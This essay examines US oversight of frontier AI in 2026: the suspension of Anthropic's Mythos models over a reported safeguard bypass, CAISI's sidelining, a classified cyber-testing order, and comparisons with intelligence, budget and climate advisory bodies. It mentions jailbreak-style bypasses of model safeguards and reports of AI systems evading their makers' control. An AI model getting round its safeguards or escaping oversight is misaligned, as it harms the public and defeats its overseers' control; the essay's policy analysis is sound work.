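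That comparison would not fully answer the officials' concern about what an attacker might get from a more powerful model once its safeguards failed. Amazon's researchers may have found only a small part of what such an attacker could get. Security specialists distinguish a narrow bypass, which works for certain requests, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal bypass, but admitted that someone would probably find one eventually.

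Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite suggest that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think no company can currently build such safeguards. Anthropic pointed out that under that standard the government would have had to withdraw every frontier model. Officials told Axios that they applied the standard only to models at the level of Mythos or above, but they did not publish a definition of that level.

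### Whose assessment counted

Officials had at least three sources of technical advice. Amazon had supplied the report that prompted the decision. The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects government networks, had been urging emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, and added about 50 more after officials approved it.

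CAISI was the third source. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the unit seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its results had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser.

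Anthropic had a limited chance to reply. It argued its case by telephone and had seen a report it believed was the basis for the decision, but the government gave it only spoken evidence and a letter without specific details. The outside experts were heard only after the models had gone offline.

The government then did its own testing. An unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem, and that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate. Anthropic made further changes, agency heads gradually approved them, and the models returned on 1 July. If this account is accurate, government specialists could reject Anthropic's assurances because they had direct access to the models, which officials could not have done from Amazon's report alone.

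The tests didn't settle the original dispute. They showed at most that Anthropic's first changes fell short of the government's standard and its later ones met it. Neither agency has published its results or a comparison with rival models, so outsiders can't tell whether the bypass had been dangerous or whether the standard was reasonable. Someone may also find another bypass despite the July approval.

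Officials didn't need proof of a catastrophe to justify a short suspension, because they could reverse a shutdown but might not have been able to undo a serious cyberattack. However, the shutdown also carried security risks, since companies and allied governments were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the decision "baffling" and contrasted it with the administration's willingness to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

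### Was it about security or about Anthropic?

The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months. Sacks had accused the company of using fear to get regulations that suited it. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they failed to agree, the government told all federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never applied to an American business. "They screwed us," one official told Axios after the June shutdown.

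Other evidence suggests that the security concern was real. The NSA had no obvious stake in the contract dispute. The administration also delayed OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, before approving it, although OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. Bessent, who had relayed Amazon's warning, later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access to Anthropic's models. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated.

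Officials could have had both motives. Those who already distrusted Anthropic may have found Amazon's report more convincing than they would have found the same report about a company they liked. Unnamed sources can't settle this, because people seldom know how they would have reacted to a different company and have reasons to make their own conduct look good. Internal test results and emails would help, as the authors' emails did in the lawsuit over the climate report, but nobody has released them.

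Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the shutdown on itself. Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security. Two days before the shutdown, Amodei had called for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

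### A classified test for hacking ability

The executive order that officials accused Anthropic of ignoring was only ten days old when they acted. Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a weaker version that cut the government's period for reviewing a model from 90 days to 30.

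Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a new system for reviewing models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
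3. Developers who volunteer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with selected partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of important systems can strengthen their defences first.

None of this was in place when Fable was released, so it is hard to see which part of the order Anthropic could have broken. The order also states that it doesn't authorize compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the administration used export controls to much the same effect, and one person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the export controls were on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the underlying powers for AI systems that people use over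 the internet.

There is a good argument for keeping some tests secret, since an enemy who knew exactly what the government could detect might design an attack it would miss. Hickok, who runs an organization that campaigns on AI policy, accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), but objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives its auditors no role. Hickok adds that companies will find it hard to challenge a decision if they can't see how officials reached it.

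Unlike an intelligence estimate, the NSA director's decision doesn't have to include dissents. The director must consult other officials, but nobody has to record their objections. If a president announced that the NSA had found a model safe, Congress would have no routine way to learn that the cybersecurity agency had disagreed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps in the order. Developers may decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find a model's dangers, and the agencies received no new money for the work. The order also deals mainly with cyberattacks and provides no comparable test for whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

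Officials finished the voluntary framework in August. By 10 September they hadn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Directors and reports at CAISI

The order doesn't name CAISI, although CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test companies' models. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the standards institute that houses CAISI.

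In April the department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then removed him four days into the job. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the Washington Post reported that he was removed after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The department's account, carried by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, is that it had decided to go in a different direction and chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities. This account gives no reason for the change, so it doesn't contradict the Post's.

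A director who has to judge a former employer's products has a possible conflict of interest, and agencies usually keep the director out of decisions about that employer. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, but the reports mention only Anthropic as the problem, which suggests hostility to one company more than a general rule about conflicts.

His successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). The department expected to name a permanent replacement within weeks but had not done so by early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Arvind Raman, who heads the parent institute, was also running CAISI.

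Days after the June order, news emerged that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The Wall Street Journal's headline linked the decision to growing national-security concerns. A detailed report on a model's capabilities might show attackers which model to use, or which weaknesses the government's testers had missed. The administration has not publicly explained why CAISI couldn't remove such details and publish the rest, for example as a summary with only overall scores.

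Members of both parties objected. In a letter on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the NSA's new role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that CAISI's reports help American researchers and have warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

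Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the administration had removed directors and blocked reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He gave Lutnick until 1 September to answer. He complained in particular that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although Trump had asked for them in his AI plan. The security argument for withholding these findings is weak, since knowing that a Chinese chatbot avoids certain subjects gives a hacker little help.

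Khanna's letter also shows that the halt was only partial. In July CAISI and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. If the government publishes unfavorable findings about Chinese models but keeps its findings on American ones secret, for whatever reason, readers will get a distorted comparison even when every published report is accurate.

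In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, according to a report by The Information summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think closer contact might bring more attention and money to the unit, whose regular budget is only $10 million a year.

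CAISI's marginal role in June somewhat supports the second view, because an independent assessment does little good if decision-makers ignore it. But staff who work for the president's advisers and can't publish have less protection if those advisers dislike their findings, and they know what happened to Burns. None of these reports describes CAISI changing a finding to please officials. If staff censored themselves, as Curlee expects analysts to do after a colleague's removal, outsiders would probably not find out.

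The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On its official web page, NIST describes the center as industry's main contact in government for testing and research. CAISSI therefore has to keep the goodwill of companies whose products it may need to criticize.

### From a "hoax" to a task force

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Two weeks later, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, he met the leaders of large AI companies at the White House. Several signed a voluntary safety accord that Trump called "morally binding". He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November the administration had not explained how it would check what they did.

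On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named for his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton in charge. Clayton is the director of national intelligence, the post Tulsi Gabbard held during the dispute over Venezuela's gangs. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It also has to reconcile bitterly divided factions in the Cabinet, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

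Trump's change was smaller than it may seem, because a president can think extinction is a fantasy and still worry about AI systems that break into computer networks. It's also unclear why he changed. The incidents gave him new evidence and alarmed voters, and a politician might have created the same task force for either reason.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) names the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government early about security breaches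 and failed safeguards.

The White House said the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The meeting's leaders did, however, warn companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". On 3 December, they and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is still not binding. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who reports problems may lose the client.

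### The advisers who will assess the risk

At its first meeting the task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biological security and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last two go beyond the June executive order and give the council a chance to examine dangers for which the government has no comparable tests.

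Trump had appointed most of the council in March 2026, with Sacks and Kratsios as its chairmen. The members included:

- Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, two companies that develop frontier models
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, which sell the chips that AI systems run on
- Larry Ellison of Oracle and Michael Dell of Dell, which supply data centres and computers for AI
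- Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against California's SB 1047

These people know a great deal about the industry, and most would lose money if the government restricted it severely. The council has few scientists, among them the physicist John Martinis, and none of its members is best known for research on the dangers of AI. Trump did not pick them for this report, whereas the organizers of Team B picked its members for that exercise in 1976. But the task force could have asked a more balanced body, such as the National Academies.

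By Calvert's reasoning, officials would learn much more from a warning by this council than from reassurance. An exception is a warning about Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Neither company had anyone on the council when Trump appointed it, while two of their main rivals, Meta and Google, did. Such a warning could help some members' businesses, so officials would need to check whether the council had applied the same standard to those rivals' models.

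Sacks and Kratsios have other roles that bear on the report. Sacks reportedly helped stop the first draft of the June order. Kratsios is one of the two White House officials who were to supervise CAISI's senior staff. He could give the council access to unpublished test results, which would improve its evidence. But the council would then get its data from the same White House office that officials rely on for their other advice, so agreement between the council and that advice would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

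The council is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Wright's department violated through its climate group. But the Act lets the council withhold classified material, which could include most of the evidence on cyberattacks. No published account of the October meeting mentions outside reviewers or a right for CAISI's staff to add dissents.

### The Pentagon's separate review

Congress ordered another assessment in the defence authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year, which told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how advanced AI may develop, including into systems that match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. It must also consider what rival countries are doing, how the armed forces should adopt such systems, and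 how people would keep control of them.

Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, about two weeks before the task force's deadline. The members are senior defence officials, whose department wants to use the most powerful models and fought Anthropic over limits on their use. They therefore have reasons to take foreign AI programmes seriously, and perhaps to accept more risk from their own. But they don't own the companies, and they answer to congressional committees as well as to the president. Legislators who receive both reports could compare the two groups' conclusions about control of advanced models, provided they have access to any important parts that are classified.

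## Rules that kept assessments independent, and whether AI bodies have them

The science council and the Pentagon committee now assessing AI risk both answer to officials who may dislike their conclusions. Intelligence analysts, budget forecasters and climate scientists have worked in that position for decades, under rules meant to protect their findings. Their experience is the best available guide to whether the new AI bodies could deliver bad news.

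### Who may write a footnote

Recorded dissent in American intelligence goes back to October 1950, when Walter Bedell Smith, the director of central intelligence, told the heads of the other agencies that the national estimates were his responsibility. They could not make him change his text, but an agency that disagreed did not have to endorse it and could state its own view in a footnote.

The procedure has changed little. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (2011) describes how agencies' representatives go through a draft line by line before their chiefs review it. An agency that still objects will record its dissent in a footnote, which others may quietly join, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). The newspaper says everyone accepts dissent in principle but regards the practice as bad manners.

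Dissent is easiest for analysts whose own department supports them. The Energy and State Departments could object to the CIA's view of Iraq's aluminium tubes because their analysts didn't work for the CIA. A CIA analyst who agreed with them could not add a dissenting footnote. The law doesn't quite guarantee departments a footnote either. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes the requirement to include alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", so the people responsible for the main text also decide whether to include objections to it.

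A printed dissent also gives officials a second opinion to choose from. In the April 2025 memo on Venezuela, FBI analysts agreed with most of the assessment but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped members of Tren de Aragua migrate and used them as proxies abroad. Migrants facing deportation, represented by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, then took the government to a federal appeals court. According to the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), the government's lawyers relied heavily on a separate FBI report and did not submit the joint memo, which reached the opposite conclusion. The ACLU asked the judges to admit the memo, and the government opposed the request.

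The migrants' lawyers had the memo only because the government had released it under the Freedom of Information Act. Because the memo included both views, they could show that the FBI was in the minority. Judges who saw only the FBI's report could have taken it for the view of the whole government.

### A common vocabulary for doubt

In 2004, after the September 2001 attacks and the failed intelligence assessments of Iraq's weapons, Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and required it to make someone responsible for keeping finished analysis objective and independent of political considerations. The office issued written standards in 2007 and last revised them in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

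ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, and say how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Where appropriate, they should name the signs that would change their minds. They must use fixed terms for probability, such as "very unlikely" for 5–20% and "likely" for 55–80%. An analyst can be highly confident that an event has only a 10% chance, but readers confuse confidence with probability, so analysts may not state both in the same sentence.

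These terms work less well for rare disasters. The lowest, "almost no chance", covers 1–5%, so none covers the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave in the 2023 study of AI experts. A body assessing AI catastrophes would need finer terms for small probabilities, or numbers.

Each agency has to train its analysts in the standards every year and check its reports against them. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, credit the directive with modest improvements, mainly in making different agencies' reports easier to compare. Curlee points out elsewhere that it binds analysts but not the leaders who suppress their work. Leaders can even use it against analysts. The CIA's director retracted 19 finished reports, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, saying they had failed to meet standards of objectivity.

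### What the ombudsman found in 2020

An analyst who thinks someone has distorted a report can complain to an ombudsman. The ombudsman may counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but the directive does not authorize the ombudsman to restore a deleted passage or save anyone's job. Analysts outside ODNI must normally complain within their own agency first.

On 29 October 2020, leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, whether anyone had politicized reporting on foreign interference in that year's election. In his answer, which ODNI (2021) released in unclassified form, he said people had done so "from above and below".

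The acting director, Richard Grenell, held up a memo on election threats for weeks, and Zulauf judged that edits to it were politically motivated. Grenell's successor, John Ratcliffe, insisted on adding material about China over the analysts' objections. Lower down, some China specialists were reluctant to bring their work forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies. CIA managers also pressed members of the National Intelligence Council to withdraw a memo that gave an alternative view of China. The memo still came out, but some of those members were on loan from the CIA and would have to return there for their next job.

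Other ODNI staff checked the finished reports against the analytic standards and found no politicization, but Zulauf found it by interviewing people and reading emails about the drafts. A report can still meet all of those standards after an editor has removed its most important sentence, so a body that wants to detect interference has to keep its drafts.

Zulauf's inquiry also had limits. He couldn't interview Grenell or his staff because they had left the office, and he reported on 6 January 2021, two months after the election. The next day Ratcliffe issued his own statement, which repeated the half of Zulauf's findings that suited him. It said that analysts who held the alternative view of China had come under "undue pressure", according to The Washington Times (2021).

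### The council after Venezuela

The dispute over Venezuela tested all these rules at once, and they protected the text well. Joe Kent, an aide to the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, told the National Intelligence Council to "rethink", but its final memo, *Venezuela* (2025), still concluded that Venezuela's government did not control the gang. CSIS notes that the memo also included the FBI's dissent, a list of signs that would change the analysts' minds, and half a page on why the agencies trusted different sources.

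The rules did not protect the people responsible for the memo. The government released it on 5 May, and eight days later Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. By law, council members "serve at the pleasure" of the director, and the Senate has no vote on their appointment or removal.

Gabbard's office and its staff gave several reasons for the dismissals:

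- The two had opposed President Trump, according to an email quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which gave no examples.
- Whistleblowers had accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda, as Colorado Politics (2025) reported.
- They had allegedly leaked to the press. The Independent's *Gabbard fires top officials for alleged leaking* adds that a member of Gabbard's staff denied that the memo's conclusion played any part.

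The office published no evidence for any of these charges, and Kent had already tried to change the memo. Leaking secrets would be a proper reason to dismiss an intelligence officer, but opposing a president's agenda would matter only if it had affected the analysis, and nobody has pointed to a passage where it did.

Gabbard then required that she or her deputy for mission integration, William Ruger, approve everything the council produced. One intelligence official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that the extra steps had reduced its output to "a trickle". Gabbard's office replied that directors normally review such reports and that the new checks kept politics out of them. A former council member said they had never heard of that much intervention.

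The ombudsman reports to the deputy for mission integration, so an analyst who thought Ruger was holding up a report for political reasons would have had to complain to someone who worked for him.

The approval rule didn't protect Ruger either. Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no background in intelligence. Within a week Ruger was on administrative leave, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). About 20 members of the council's staff left or lost their posts, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. By July the whole office had little more than half the 2,000 people it employed in January 2025, according to the same paper's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026).

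People can want a smaller office without being hostile to honest analysis. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, had long wanted to shrink it, and called the return of officers to their home agencies a step in the right direction. A source told CBS News that the people removed had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). That is hard to believe of the officers responsible for Russia and China. Some critics of the cuts agree that the office had grown too large.

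None of this required new legislation. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes how the administration removed officials, revoked clearances and reorganized offices, and notes that "No related laws have been changed." The standards and the ombudsman still formally exist.

The weakened council matters for AI because Jay Clayton, Pulte's successor, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If Gabbard's approval rule still applies, an estimate that contradicted the administration's AI policy would need approval from Clayton, who is in charge of that policy, or from his deputy.

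Curlee wants Congress to write the standards into law and to require notice before anyone removes the council's chair. Curlee would also give the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. Those protections did not stop Trump from dismissing about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Notice and reporting duties would still make such a removal harder to hide.

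### Two offices that served Congress

Congress set up two expert offices partly to depend less on the executive branch for information. The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, studied subjects from genetic engineering to missile defence until Congress closed it in 1995. The Congressional Budget Office, founded in 1974, still estimates what proposed laws will cost.

Judged by appointments alone, the Office of Technology Assessment looked more independent than the Congressional Budget Office. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it and chose its director for a six-year term. The leaders of the House and Senate appoint the Budget Office's director for four years, so a party that controls both chambers can pick its own candidate. Either chamber can also remove the director by resolution.

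The Office of Technology Assessment showed that it could resist pressure. In 1984 it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter judged that a near-perfect missile defence in space was too remote a prospect to guide policy. The Pentagon, which was starting a large programme to build one, demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office asked outside experts to review the paper and kept it in circulation.

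The office had no protection against losing its budget. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut the legislature's own spending, and the office cost about $22 million a year. Critics said its studies took too long, often around two years, and duplicated work available elsewhere. Some of its supporters suspected that conservatives were also retaliating over missile defence. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it.

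The Budget Office has angered both parties. In 1994, when Democrats controlled Congress, its director, Robert Reischauer, decided that the compulsory premiums in President Clinton's health plan belonged in the federal budget, which made the plan look like a huge expansion of government. In 2017 the office estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Some House Republicans proposed abolishing its 89-person budget analysis division, but most of the House voted against the proposal.

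One likely reason for the difference is that Congress can't easily work without the Budget Office. The law requires it to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and legislators use the figures to enforce their own budget rules. If they abolished it, they would have to find another source of estimates or accept the White House's. Bills didn't need a technology assessment to pass. Committees requested these studies when they wanted them, so closing the Office of Technology Assessment mainly affected the people who valued its work.

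Two cases can't prove that this explains the outcome. The offices also differed in size, speed, subject and number of regular users, and each difference fits the outcome equally well. A budget estimate may be more useful to a politician than a long study of a new technology. To separate these explanations, researchers would need other cases, such as a slow office whose work the law required or a fast one whose work was optional.

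The National Intelligence Council is a partial counterexample. The law requires it to write national estimates, but that didn't prevent the removal of its leaders and much of its staff. The Budget Office may be better protected because hundreds of legislators from both parties need its figures, while the council works mainly for an administration that disliked its findings.

Politicians can also get around an office without abolishing it. In June 2025 the Budget Office estimated that the Senate version of Trump's tax bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans measured the bill against a different baseline, which assumed that expiring tax cuts would continue. On that basis the bill reduced deficits by about $0.5 trillion. The office calculated and published both figures, so voters could see the effect of the change, but Republicans used the one that let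 the bill pass under the Senate's budget rules.

### Letting governments approve the text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations set up in 1988, deals with political pressure by giving governments a formal part in the process. Its 195 member governments and observer organizations nominate authors, who work unpaid, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects among the nominees. For the assessment it completed in 2023, the panel chose 721 experts from 2,858 nominees, considering their expertise and the balance of regions and sexes.

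The authors write long chapters, which outside experts and governments review in two rounds. Governments accept the chapters as a whole but approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, at a meeting that can last a week or more. The authors attend and can reject any wording that the chapters don't support. Governments decide by consensus, so a few determined delegations can hold up a sentence until the others agree to change or drop it.

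This gives the summary unusual authority. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia approve the same sentences as island states that fear rising seas, so none can easily dismiss the findings later as the work of activists. Officials also have to read the text closely, which few do with an ordinary scientific report. The authors can refuse changes that contradict the evidence, so governments should be able to remove or soften true statements but not insert false ones.

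Removing true statements can mislead readers. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut figures from the summary that showed how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Some developing countries feared that rivals would use the figures against them in treaty talks. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the lead authors, complained that the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. Other authors replied that grouping countries by income was itself a political choice. The figures stayed in the full report, but most officials read only the summary.

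A consensus rule can be strict. If each of 195 governments had a 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, independently of the others, only 14% of sentences would pass without an objection. In practice, fewer governments attend, many share the same interests, and authors persuade some of them to drop their objections. But the rule still favours sentences that nobody minds, which are often the least useful for making a decision.

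Approval doesn't bind governments for long, either. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a UN climate conference from "welcoming" it. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the panel.

Governments can also act against the panel's leaders. In 2002 the Bush administration declined to nominate the panel's chairman, Robert Watson, for another term, after the oil company ExxonMobil had asked in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. Other governments elected Rajendra Pachauri, whom the United States supported. Replacing Watson did not change the panel's main conclusion that people were warming the climate, which it went on to state with growing confidence. The panel's hundreds of authors don't owe their careers to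 the chair, so they are harder to intimidate than a council of about 20 people.

### Who controls the AI bodies

The international AI bodies have borrowed parts of these arrangements. The best established is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate the members of an advisory panel, who give only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the text, and no government approves the summary.

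The United States had backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one, although it had commented on drafts. The Commerce Department didn't explain why. The United States had just left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, so it may have objected to international bodies in general rather than to anything in the report. The writers didn't need American approval, so the refusal didn't change the text. Under the climate panel's rules, American officials could have negotiated changes to the text and then disowned it anyway. The disadvantage of the AI report's approach is that American officials can ignore the report without contradicting anything their government has signed.

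The General Assembly created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The vote on the appointments was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must write a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it.

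The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that can send a formal alert to the European Commission, the EU's executive, if its members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across Europe. The Commission can then demand information from the company and test the model, with or without outside experts. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

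The UK AI Security Institute, a government unit founded in 2023, tests frontier models itself. In February 2025, ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would focus on security, not bias or freedom of speech.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The UK government chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission | The UK science and technology ministry |
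| Who pays | Mainly the UK government | The UN and voluntary donors | The EU | The UK government |
| Who controls publication | The chair and writers | The panel | Alerts go to the Commission, with no duty in the Act to publish them | The institute, as part of the ministry |
| How dissent appears | Writers weigh reviewers' objections; no named dissents required | No named dissents required | The Act is silent | No published procedure |
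| Who grants access to models | Nobody; it relies on existing research | Nobody; it has no testing powers | The Commission can compel it | Companies, by voluntary agreement |

The bodies with the most control over what they publish have the least access to the models. Bengio and colleagues can publish an unwelcome finding, but they work from existing research. If a company keeps a worrying test result to itself, they have no way to find out. The British institute can discover such a result by running its own tests, but it depends on companies for access to their models and on a ministry to pay its staff. It has no law of its own to protect it, so a minister could restrict its publications, as the American administration reportedly restricted CAISI's in June 2026.

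The EU's panel comes closest to having both, because a company can't lawfully refuse the Commission. But the Commission appoints the panel's members and decides whether to act on their alerts. If the Commission ignored an alert to avoid a trade dispute with the United States, the public might never find out.

Two of the bodies also depend on each other. The British institute runs the International AI Safety Report's secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the research the report reviews includes the British institute's tests. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be.

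None of the four bodies has to balance its members' opinions about AI risk. The UN's rules limit how many members share a nationality or employer, but everyone on a panel drawn from 40 countries could still think the danger is remote. American law does require advisory committees to balance points of view, though Wright's department ignored this requirement.

Bengio is among the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, but the report's contributors hold a wide range of views. Sayash Kapoor helped write the report and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, although both argue that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Their involvement makes the shared findings more credible. But the disclaimer states only that the text doesn't necessarily represent any individual's views, so readers can't tell where Kapoor and Bengio disagree. With a named dissent on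 loss of control, for example, officials would know that they still had to settle that dispute themselves. The writers could easily add one, because they don't need anyone's permission.

None of these bodies has the legal role that seems to protect the Budget Office. Parliaments can pass bills and companies can release models without their reports. Governments could come to depend on the British institute's tests, since few others can run them. The UN panel's work and the International AI Safety Report are closer to technology assessments, which officials may stop funding even if they admire them.

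### Institutions that nobody has attacked

Observers can easily overrate a body that has never had to deliver bad news. Suppose that over ten years, eight out of ten advisory bodies never report anything their governments dislike. The other two do, and one of them gives way under pressure. Only one of the two bodies that were tested stayed independent, but an observer who counts all ten will conclude that nine did.

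The fact that a government has left a body alone is ambiguous evidence that rules protect it. Strong rules may make an attack pointless, but it may also be that the government never reads the reports, or that the staff have learned to avoid trouble. In 2024 an observer could reasonably have listed the National Intelligence Council among the best-protected bodies in Washington because it had legal standing, written standards, printed dissents and an ombudsman, even though the law already let a director dismiss its members at will.

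The record of failures is also skewed, because journalists and historians write about the disputes that became public. When a director quietly rewards a cautious draft, there is no record to study. Comparing rules can therefore identify weaknesses, such as an ombudsman who reports to the person under suspicion, more reliably than it can show that a body is safe from such pressure.

The four AI bodies in the table are all about three years old or younger. The United States withdrew political support from two of them through its refusals, but as far as the public record shows, no government has yet tried to make any of them change a finding.
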